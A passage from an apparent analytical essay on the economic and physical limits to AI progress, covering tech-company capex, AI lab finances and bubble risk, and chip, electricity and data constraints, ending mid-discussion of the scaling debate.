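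The CSET answers also concern what most limits each project, which may not be what contributed most to past growth. A shortage of talent doesn't necessarily mean that money matters less, because companies compete for researchers with salaries, and a project that lacks talent may lack the budget to hire it. But if too few trained people exist, higher pay mostly moves them between employers, and universities and immigration rules matter more.

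## How long can spending on AI keep growing?

Higher spending, and to a lesser extent longer training runs, accounts for between a quarter and three quarters of the past growth in effective compute. The limit on spending is easier to calculate than the limits on the other sources of growth, because spending cannot exceed world output.

### Who pays for AI

Most of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Together these four American technology companies spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, a 77% increase. Fitzgerald (2026) still put the total at $720–740 billion after the October results (*Follow the CAPEX*). The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of that went on other things, such as Amazon's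 warehouses, but AI explains most of the increase.

Until recently, profits from advertising, shopping and software covered all of this. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from their operations after capex, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined shortfall of about $45 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over.

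The companies fill the gap by borrowing and selling shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion in what would be its largest share sale ever, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

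The AI laboratories rent much of the resulting capacity. Anthropic published its accounts in October, before it listed on the stock market, and they are the best evidence so far on whether a frontier laboratory can cover its costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and that the operating loss was only $693 million. The net loss of $80.7 billion is misleading, because most of it is a non-cash loss that accounting rules require the company to record when notes convertible into its shares become more valuable.

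Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. It equaled 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion from its listing in November.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from leaks, and they look much worse. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relies on press reports of an investor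 presentation. Unnamed sources in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) expect the company to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to $105 billion.

### The ceiling

If the four companies' capex kept growing by 77% a year, it would rise from $725 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027 and pass $7 trillion in 2030. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If world output grows by 5% a year in money terms, the companies' capex would equal about 5% of it in 2030 and exceed all of it in 2036.

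Growth therefore has to fall long before 2046. Suppose that spending on AI could eventually reach a tenth of world output, which is generous, since investment of every kind takes only about a quarter. Capex would reach that limit in 2046 if it grew by an average of 21% a year. A few more years at 77% would take it most of the way there, so growth would have to average less than 21% for the rest of the period. AI could raise the limit by making the world richer, but if world output grew by 10% a year instead of 5%, the average for the whole period would rise only to 27%.

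Growth is likely to slow somewhat in 2027. The companies have told investors that capex will increase significantly, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in total, which would be growth of about 37%. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America's estimate is as high as $1.16 trillion, which would leave the companies $163 billion short of cash. New spenders can offset part of the slowdown. SpaceX, which now builds AI models as well as rockets, planned capex of $88 billion for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027, according to Finance.ua. Adding SpaceX to Fitzgerald's trillion would bring growth to about 56%.

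### How much revenue would justify the spending?

How much each dollar of investment must bring in per year depends on how long the things it buys last. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers and networking gear, about 65% of its recent investment in computing, over six years. Data centres make up the rest and last between seven and 40 years. If investors want a return of 10% a year, each dollar spent on servers must bring in 23 cents a year for six years, and each dollar spent on a building that lasts 20 years must bring in 12 cents a year. With Alphabet's mix, the average is 19 cents.

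The owner needs to have these 19 cents left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take half of revenue, each dollar of capex needs about 38 cents of revenue a year. The table applies this ratio to everything the four companies have bought since 2024, when they spent about $250 billion. It assumes that capex keeps growing by 77%.

| Year | Capex | Share of world output | Yearly revenue needed |
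|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% | $0.5 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% | $1.0 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% | $1.9 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 2.9% | $3.4 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% | $6.1 trillion |

The companies don't report their AI revenue separately, but most of it comes through their cloud businesses, which rent computing to others. In the third quarter Amazon's cloud had sales of $46 billion, up 39%, according to Finance.ua. Microsoft's Azure had $33.2 billion, up 48%, and Google's cloud had $30.7 billion, up 103%, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Together the three have sales at a rate of about $440 billion a year, up 55% from a year earlier.

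This is not far below the table's requirement of $0.5 trillion for 2026, but the comparison is crude. It includes much cloud revenue that has nothing to do with AI, but it leaves out the advertising revenue that AI brings Meta and Google, and a lot of the new equipment isn't running yet. Adding Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales would count much of the same money twice, because the laboratories pay it to the cloud companies as rent.

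If capital spending kept growing at its recent rate, it would become very hard to justify by 2030, because revenue would have to grow about twelvefold from 2026, to around twelve times Alphabet's current sales. A plateau is far easier to justify. If the companies held capital spending at $1 trillion a year, they would need about $2.3 trillion of revenue after six years, and the cloud businesses could reach that by growing 32% a year. Spending at or somewhat above today's level is therefore plausible.

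### Is it a bubble?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) takes the risk of a crash seriously. In November its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said the world economy was "standing on one leg", according to Daily Tribune's *IMF* (2026). She also warned that investors expect more from AI than it has yet shown it can do. The European Central Bank compares the AI boom to the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* reports the bank's warning that a sharp rise in stock-market listings often comes near a market's peak.

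Both institutions worry about debt, and the IMF also worries about circular deals, in which a technology company invests in an AI laboratory that then uses the money to buy the company's chips or cloud services. The IMF counted 14 of these deals since 2023, according to Al Bayan's *صندوق النقد*. Together, they involved about $300 billion of investment in shares, $650 billion of debt and promises of $1.4 trillion in future purchases. If a laboratory's sales disappoint, the investor's shares in it lose value and the laboratory also buys less from the investor.

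A failure elsewhere in the chain could have the same effect. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its suppliers depend on borrowed money to buy chips, and that it may not receive all the computing it has ordered if they can no longer get credit, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. The chipmaker Nvidia finances many of the deals. Tim Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, estimates that the system would lose at least $50 billion if Nvidia withdrew its commitments, Realtid's *IMF-chefen varnar* reports.

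Investors have become less patient too. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in October after keeping its spending plans and reporting its slowest advertising growth in five quarters, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Google's AI search answers also earn less from advertising than ordinary results, so AI is hurting one of the businesses that pay for it. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but got $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed sources in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

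The best reply is that customers are paying more every month. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). At the end of October its sales were running at $81 billion a year, up $10 billion from a month earlier.

Anthropic's accounts also weaken the claim that the whole AI boom consists of companies passing the same money back and forth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion left. Customers must therefore have covered most of its costs so far. The claim fits OpenAI better, because investors still pay for a large part of its purchases.

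Anthropic's growth is slowing, however. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, to $11.6 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and then rose by 47% in the third. At that rate it would still grow nearly fivefold in a year, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million back to a loss of $567 million. It also relies on five customers for about a quarter of its revenue, and Meta, one of the largest, has been trying to use Anthropic's models less.

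AI laboratories have committed to spending far more than their present sales. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $807 billion on chips, computing and data centres over the next decade, according to a New York Times count published in The Indian Express, though some of the agreements are conditional. onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) puts OpenAI's payment obligations at $750 billion by 2030. If OpenAI's revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027 and then grows by 40% a year, it will take in $746 billion over the four years to 2030, which almost covers its obligations but leaves nothing for salaries or other costs. If revenue grows by 50% a year instead, it will take in $853 billion. OpenAI also has $130 billion in hand, so it could manage, but only if its revenue triples next year and then grows very fast for three more years.

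Current sales are good evidence that spending can rise again in 2027, but poor evidence that the laboratories can meet their commitments for 2030, which depend on customers they do not yet have. A crash before then is quite possible. According to Realtid, the IMF has modelled a case in which AI disappoints, US shares fall by 20% and world output in 2028 is 1.1% below its forecast. However, Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, called the recent falls in share prices orderly.

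The depth of a crash may matter less for AI progress than how soon spending starts growing again. Halving the compute budget once would delay the field by only a few months at recent growth rates. If investors refused for a decade to pay for larger data centres, the delay would be far longer.

### What would slower spending do to AI capabilities?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to answer this. It separates training compute, C, from experimental compute, E, which researchers use to test ideas. With A for algorithmic efficiency, the time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute like this:

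**Y = F(A × C)**

F stands for whatever rule turns effective compute into a time horizon. A second equation describes how methods improve:

**growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and λ and β are positive constants. More experimental compute speeds up research, but A is in the denominator, so every improvement makes the next one harder to find. If a company used the same amount of experimental compute every year, its methods would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. To keep that percentage steady, it has to keep increasing E. In the long run, A then grows λ/β times as fast as E on a logarithmic scale.

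The researchers observed that the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates for years. Within the model, this is possible only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. They estimated the exponent at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95.

Suppose a company gets ten times as much computing for both training and experiments. Its methods eventually become about nine times as efficient, which raises effective compute about ninetyfold. The horizon then grows by a factor of 90 to the power of 0.45, or nearly eightfold. Better methods also depend on compute in the model, so if compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the horizon does too.

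As a check, the researchers looked at two families of public models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family the methods stay the same and only the compute differs, so the horizon should rise in a straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale. It nearly does, and a single slope explains 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers used their compute. But the line flattens slightly at the top, and two families are a small sample.

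For the slowdown they used OpenAI's own spending forecast of September 2025. They assumed that a dollar would go on buying more computation at the old rate. On that path OpenAI's compute keeps growing at roughly its past pace until about 2028, then more slowly, and after 2030 it continues at the slower rate. The model then gives these delays, compared with a simple extension of the old trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
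|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and AI becomes able to do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

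The dates in this forecast are already outdated. It assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months, but METR's later measurements put the doubling time at about four months or less. If the horizon was around 16 hours in the middle of 2026 and keeps doubling every four months, it will pass a working month, about 167 hours, before the end of 2027. A slowdown that starts in 2028 could then delay only later milestones.

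OpenAI has also raised its spending plans. It told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of around $600 billion, and a presentation in July put it at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Over twenty years, however, the budget's growth rate matters more than its size in any one year. At the model's past growth rate, having 43% more compute throughout would bring each milestone forward by about four months.

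In the same model, the ceiling on spending would slow progress considerably but come nowhere near stopping it. If budgets grow by 21% a year, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and research keeps its share of compute, total compute grows about 1.7-fold a year and the horizon doubles roughly every 16 months. That is less than half as fast as the old seven-month trend, but it still means 15 doublings by 2046, enough to multiply today's horizon by more than 30,000.

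All of these delays rest on the assumption that better methods come only from experimental compute. If methods kept improving at the old rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter, rather than half. The truth is probably in between, since ideas come from people as well as machines. Whitfill and his colleagues modelled a case in which researchers' labour counts for two thirds of the research effort and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. The horizon's growth still slowed by about 45%, because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

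AI systems that can do research would change that result, as the researchers acknowledge when they exclude a takeoff driven by software alone. With the same weights, research labour would have to grow roughly sixfold a year to make up for a halving in the growth of compute. No company can hire that fast, so almost all of the extra labour would have to come from AI.

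## Could chips, electricity or data run short?

Money speeds up AI only if companies can use it to get chips, electricity to run them and data to train on. Suppliers need time to produce more of all three.

### Chips

Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard AI chip of 2023) that could do the same work. The total passed 15 million around the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

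To make an AI chip, a factory called a fab first prints the processor's circuits on wafers, which are round slices of silicon. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The main packaging process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also prints the processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals.

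Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. TSMC has roughly doubled its packaging capacity every year since the end of 2023, when it could package about 15,000 wafers a month. Capacity reached about 35,000 a year later, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts it at 130,000 by the end of 2026 and reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Outside estimates differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives 106,000 for 2026 and 227,000 for 2027.

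Even so, TSMC's chief executive told investors in July that packaging capacity was still "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). New lines need specially trained staff and machines from many suppliers. Reportedly, the machines used to arrive in three to six months and now take as long as eight. TSMC usually bargains for discounts, but this year it accepted the existing prices to get its machines on time, according to Tom's Hardware. Money can therefore get a company its machines sooner, and the past three years suggest that it can double packaging capacity in about a year.

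Memory has been slower to expand. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity, and much of the early growth came from converting lines that had made ordinary memory. One analyst firm expected HBM output to grow by 45% a year from 2023 to 2028, about half as fast as packaging has grown. A new memory factory usually takes at least two years to build and equip.

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Part of memory's rise may reflect chips with more memory, but buyers are also paying higher prices. According to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Microsoft's planned capital spending of $190 billion for its 2026 financial year includes about $25 billion (13%) for higher component prices, which buys no extra computing.

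The third step, printing the processors, had plenty of spare capacity until recently. In 2024 the H100 used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips, so AI companies could grow by outbidding phone makers for wafers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that much of AI's early speed came from such advantages, which will eventually run out. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs.

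The fabs now seem to have almost no spare capacity. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two most advanced generations, 3nm and 2nm, were both in short supply in September. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew by only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that it could grow by 27% a year if the company raised its investment by 50% annually. Suppose the chips from each wafer also do 44% more computation every year. Once AI has taken all the wafers it can from other products, computing output would then grow about 1.8-fold a year, well below the recent 2.5-fold. A fab takes around three years to build and equip, so money spent today has little effect before about 2029.

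### The risk from Taiwan

Most of TSMC's advanced fabs and packaging plants are in Taiwan, which China claims. TSMC also makes advanced wafers in Arizona, but some still go to Taiwan for packaging, according to AsiaAI.FYI. The American company GlobalFoundries has agreed to produce the silicon wiring layers for CoWoS in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract. Production should increase in the first half of 2028, but other packaging steps would still have to be done elsewhere.

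A blockade, a war or a major earthquake could stop Taiwan's chip exports. The chips already in data centres would go on working, so AI companies could keep running their present models and even train new ones, but their computing capacity would stop growing. If it would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, they would have 40% of the expected computing after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. Samsung and Intel could replace some of the lost chips, but neither could replace most of them quickly, and it would take years to build new fabs and train the engineers.

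Nobody has a reliable probability for a halt in chip exports, but even a 1% chance each year adds up to 18% by 2046, and a 2% chance adds up to 33%. Companies can reduce the damage by paying for factories elsewhere in advance, because once exports had stopped, no amount of money would replace the lost chips within a year or two.

### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects about 950 for 2030. These totals equal average power draws of 55 and 108 gigawatts (GW). A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use. AI chips needed more than 10 GW at the start of 2026, and by July AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

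The IEA's projection, which implies growth of 14% a year, is hard to reconcile with the growth in chips. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips do 28% more work per watt each year, AI's power demand almost doubles annually. Starting from 10 GW, it would reach about 280 GW by the end of 2030, far more than the IEA expects for all the world's data centres combined. Either the IEA's figure is much too low, or the growth in chips will slow well before 2030.

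So far power has not stopped companies from building very large sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW, slightly more than San Diego's average demand. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At the sites tracked in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, developers needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1,000 MW, though some of these dates are projections.

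The electricity grid expands much more slowly. In the United States, new power plants have recently waited an average of five years to connect. A transmission line takes about ten years, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Companies can avoid part of the wait by building their own power plants next to the data centre, since a gas or solar plant can be ready in under two years.

This is expensive by the standards of the power industry but cheap compared with the chips. In Epoch AI's 2024 figures, a gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Even with carbon capture, building and running the plants would have added only about 20% to the cost of the hardware. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 GW a year, but if AI's demand for power kept doubling, the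 world would need to add more than 100 GW in 2030 alone. A rush of orders would also lengthen the wait for turbines and transformers.

Opponents can block even a well-funded project. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to cap it at 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement avoided the shared costs of the grid. People who live near proposed sites often object to noise, water use and possible increases in their electricity bills, and a private gas plant adds air pollution. A developer blocked in one county can usually move to another, so local opposition probably affects where companies build more than how much. If whole states or countries opposed data centres, companies would have far fewer places to build.

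### Data

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest known training set in 2024 contained about 15 trillion of them. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens without duplicates, with a range from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion if private data counts. The web grows slowly compared with AI, and Epoch AI expected this stock to grow only 50% by 2030.

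Using all of the web would give developers about 30 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would also be 30 times as large, and training it would take 900 times as much compute, about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold a year from its 2024 level, it would reach that amount in about five years. Images and video could each add roughly as much material as text, which would allow training runs about ten times larger, but nobody knows how much a model learns about reasoning from video.

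Money can do little to increase the amount that people write, but it can buy access to existing text. OpenAI, for example, has signed licences with publishers including The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media. Companies can also pay experts to write examples, but these amount to a tiny fraction of the text on the web.

The more promising way to get more data is to have models produce it. For example, a model writes many solutions to a programming problem, a program tests them, and the developer trains a new model on the ones that work. This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Developers can also skip the dataset and reward the model directly whenever its answer passes the check, which is how they train reasoning models. Genewein and colleagues think that training on data from a model's own activity, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage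 of high-quality text relatively smoothly.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that generating good synthetic text would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that would set a developer back by about five months. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind trained entirely on games it played against itself, is a less favourable precedent. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to play the games as to learn from them. At that ratio, the delay would be almost three years.

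Synthetic data also has a quality problem. Models trained too heavily on other models' output can get worse, which researchers call model collapse. If the check on the answers sometimes passes wrong ones, there is a limit to how much more data can help. Good checks exist for code and mathematics, but checking a business plan or a research proposal means relying on the opinion of a person or another model. METR found that models do worse on open-ended tasks. This is consistent with useful training data being plentiful mainly where a program can mark the answers, although open-ended tasks may also just be harder.

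### Epoch AI's analysis of scaling to 2030

The 2024 analysis examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would take the largest run from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹. The researchers estimated how much of each input would be available in 2030 and how much of it one company could get. From this they calculated the largest possible training run, assuming it lasted two to nine months. They ran the calculation many times with different plausible assumptions to get a range for each constraint.

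The central calculation for electricity starts with the capacity of American data centres, which was about 40 GW and would reach 90 GW in 2030 if it grew by 15% a year. Ordinary internet services would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might control a third of that and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training drew 27 MW. The researchers expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, simpler number formats to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW, which would fit within the expected power supply.

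| Constraint | Largest possible training run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP |

Latency, the time signals take to pass through the model and between chips, limits the size of training runs. A model processes its data in batches, one after another, and learns little more from a very large batch than from a moderately large one. Larger models also take longer to process each batch, so at some size the training run can't finish in time, however many chips it has.

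The researchers concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was feasible, and that electricity would probably run short first, then chips. They thought electricity supply would be easier to expand than chip production, because the power industry is less concentrated and has managed large expansions before. Data was the most uncertain constraint.

Companies have since built at least as fast as the analysis projected. Its projections had chip production growing by between 30% and 100% a year, and packaging capacity has grown at the top of that range. They had the largest sites reaching between 1 and 5 GW by 2030, and the first site passed 1 GW four years early. The analysis implied that the world would need about 100 million H100 equivalents in 2030. The world will have that many in early 2028 if the recent growth rate continues, or in 2029 if growth slows to 1.8-fold a year.

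The largest data centre in May 2026, a Meta site called Prometheus, had the computing power of 760,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. If Meta used the site's chips as efficiently as those it used for Llama 3.1, it could complete a training run of 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is about three times the size implied by the fourfold trend for that date. Plans for 2028 include a site nearly five times as large.

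Training runs seem to have fallen behind the hardware. Epoch AI reports that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers now publish little about their training runs, so larger ones may exist. But if Grok 4's were still the largest at the end of 2026, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

The likely reason is that companies have found other uses for their chips. AI's power demand has recently been split about equally among training, experiments and serving users, according to Epoch AI. If a company used a third of its capacity for its largest run instead of 80%, the 8 GW in the calculation above would shrink to 3.3 GW, too little for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The analysis also assumed that one company would have a third of US AI capacity, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used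 only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A laboratory could still pause other work for a few months to do a very large run, but it would have to turn away paying customers.

Epoch AI's later work reaches the same main conclusion but raises the estimate of the power needed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI reports that a study with the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 will need between 4 and 16 GW. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found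 continued growth feasible, but it listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips and energy as the most credible reasons the trend might break.

### The price of computation after 2030

As spending growth slows, the falling price of computation will matter more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. Most of that growth came from smaller transistors, which use less energy and let manufacturers fit more of them on a wafer. AI chips have also improved by using circuits built mainly to multiply tables of numbers, and by rounding those numbers more heavily. An H100 chip does twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

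Transistors can't shrink much further, since some of their parts are already only a few dozen atoms across. Chips could still improve in other ways, but most of these improvements can happen only once or a few times. Going from 8-bit to 1-bit numbers allows just three more halvings, and accuracy would fall long before the last one. Engineers can stack circuits in layers and put memory closer to the processor, which saves time and energy when moving data, though stacked circuits are harder to cool. Competition could cut Nvidia's large profit margins. Google's own chips are already a serious alternative, and in the third quarter of 2026 its partner Broadcom shipped enough of them to match the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the second quarter.

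Fabs and chips now become obsolete within a few years because better ones replace them. The end of shrinking would at least let owners use them until they wore out, spreading the cost over many more years.

Small differences in how fast computation per dollar grows each year add up to large ones by 2046. At 1.5-fold a year, a dollar would buy about 3,300 times as much computation as it does now. At 1.2-fold it would buy 38 times as much, and at 1.1-fold only 7 times. The six-decade record supports the first figure, but it depended heavily on shrinking transistors. A new kind of device could restore the old rate, but nobody can say when or whether one will arrive.

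Electricity may become the harder limit. The price of chips per operation has halved every two years, but the energy they use per operation has halved only every three. The power needed to run a dollar's worth of chips therefore doubles every six years. Epoch AI expected the cost of power to rise from 20% of the cost of the chips in 2024 to 40% in 2030. If both trends continued, power would cost as much as the chips by about 2038, and cheaper chips would then do much less to lower the price of AI.

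The scenario in which AI budgets grow by 21% a year until 2046 runs into the same problem. Computing would grow 1.7-fold a year but energy efficiency only 1.28-fold. If AI draws 20 GW today, it would need about 5,400 GW in 2046, one and a half times all the electricity the world now generates. Building that much capacity would be very hard even with twenty years' notice, so computing would probably grow less than 1.7-fold a year unless chips became more efficient much faster than they have so far.

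### Which shortage binds in late 2026?

Computing power is now scarce. Epoch AI found in May that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. It also concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Developers are still finding enough electricity for record-sized data centers, which leaves chips as the immediate obstacle.

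The shortage within chip production is most likely memory. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (techsoda, 2026) cites estimates that TSMC's packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% early in the year to 10% by the end. If packaging were still the main constraint, this should have shortened the wait for AI chips, but it did not, because manufacturers could not get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Has HBM replaced CoWoS as the binding constraint on AI accelerator output?* (AlphaSteve, 2026), an unsigned analysis, reports that Nvidia's chief executive also named memory as the main bottleneck. AsiaAI.FYI disagrees and expects packaging to remain a significant bottleneck until at least 2028. The disagreement matters little in practice, because the most advanced fabs are also short of capacity, and extra memory would soon leave manufacturers waiting for packaging or processors.

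More spending can probably end the memory and packaging shortages within five years, since new plants take two or three years to build and companies are already building them. It can also secure most of the electricity needed, at a higher price and with more private power plants, unless demand keeps doubling every year. It can speed up the construction of fabs, but probably not enough to sustain 2.5-fold growth in computing. It can pay for more checkable training tasks and the compute to train on them, but it can't add much to the stock of human writing. Five years is too short to move most advanced chipmaking out of Taiwan.

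## Does further progress depend on new ideas?

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, said in 1977 that the field still needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He said it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He thought the work would take between five and 500 years, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early predictions about AI for the Open Philanthropy Project.

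The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. The capital expenditure that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet plan for 2026 would pay for about twenty such projects. It is harder to say whether AI still needs an insight on the scale of Einstein's. If it does, more data centres may do little to bring that insight closer. If present methods need only more computing and steady refinement, money can buy progress until chips or electricity run short.

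New ideas are a technical factor, so if further progress depends on them, money, technical factors and science policy could still set the pace. But the pace would be much harder to predict, and money would matter less unless funding also produced new ideas.

### The dispute over scaling

Scaling means improving AI systems by using more compute and data with broadly the same methods. The classic argument for it is Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, pointed out that researchers in chess, Go and speech recognition had spent years building human knowledge into their programs, but simpler methods that used far more computation beat them. Supporters of scaling add that language models' errors have fallen along a smooth curve as compute has grown. They accept that invention will continue, but think the usual supply of small improvements will be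 enough. Sutton doubts that language models are a good application of his lesson, because they learn from human writing instead of their own experience.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong foundation. He favours "world models", which learn from physical data instead of language alone, as Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. One of LeCun's arguments is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance, e, of taking the answer off course. If the errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is:

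**P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ**

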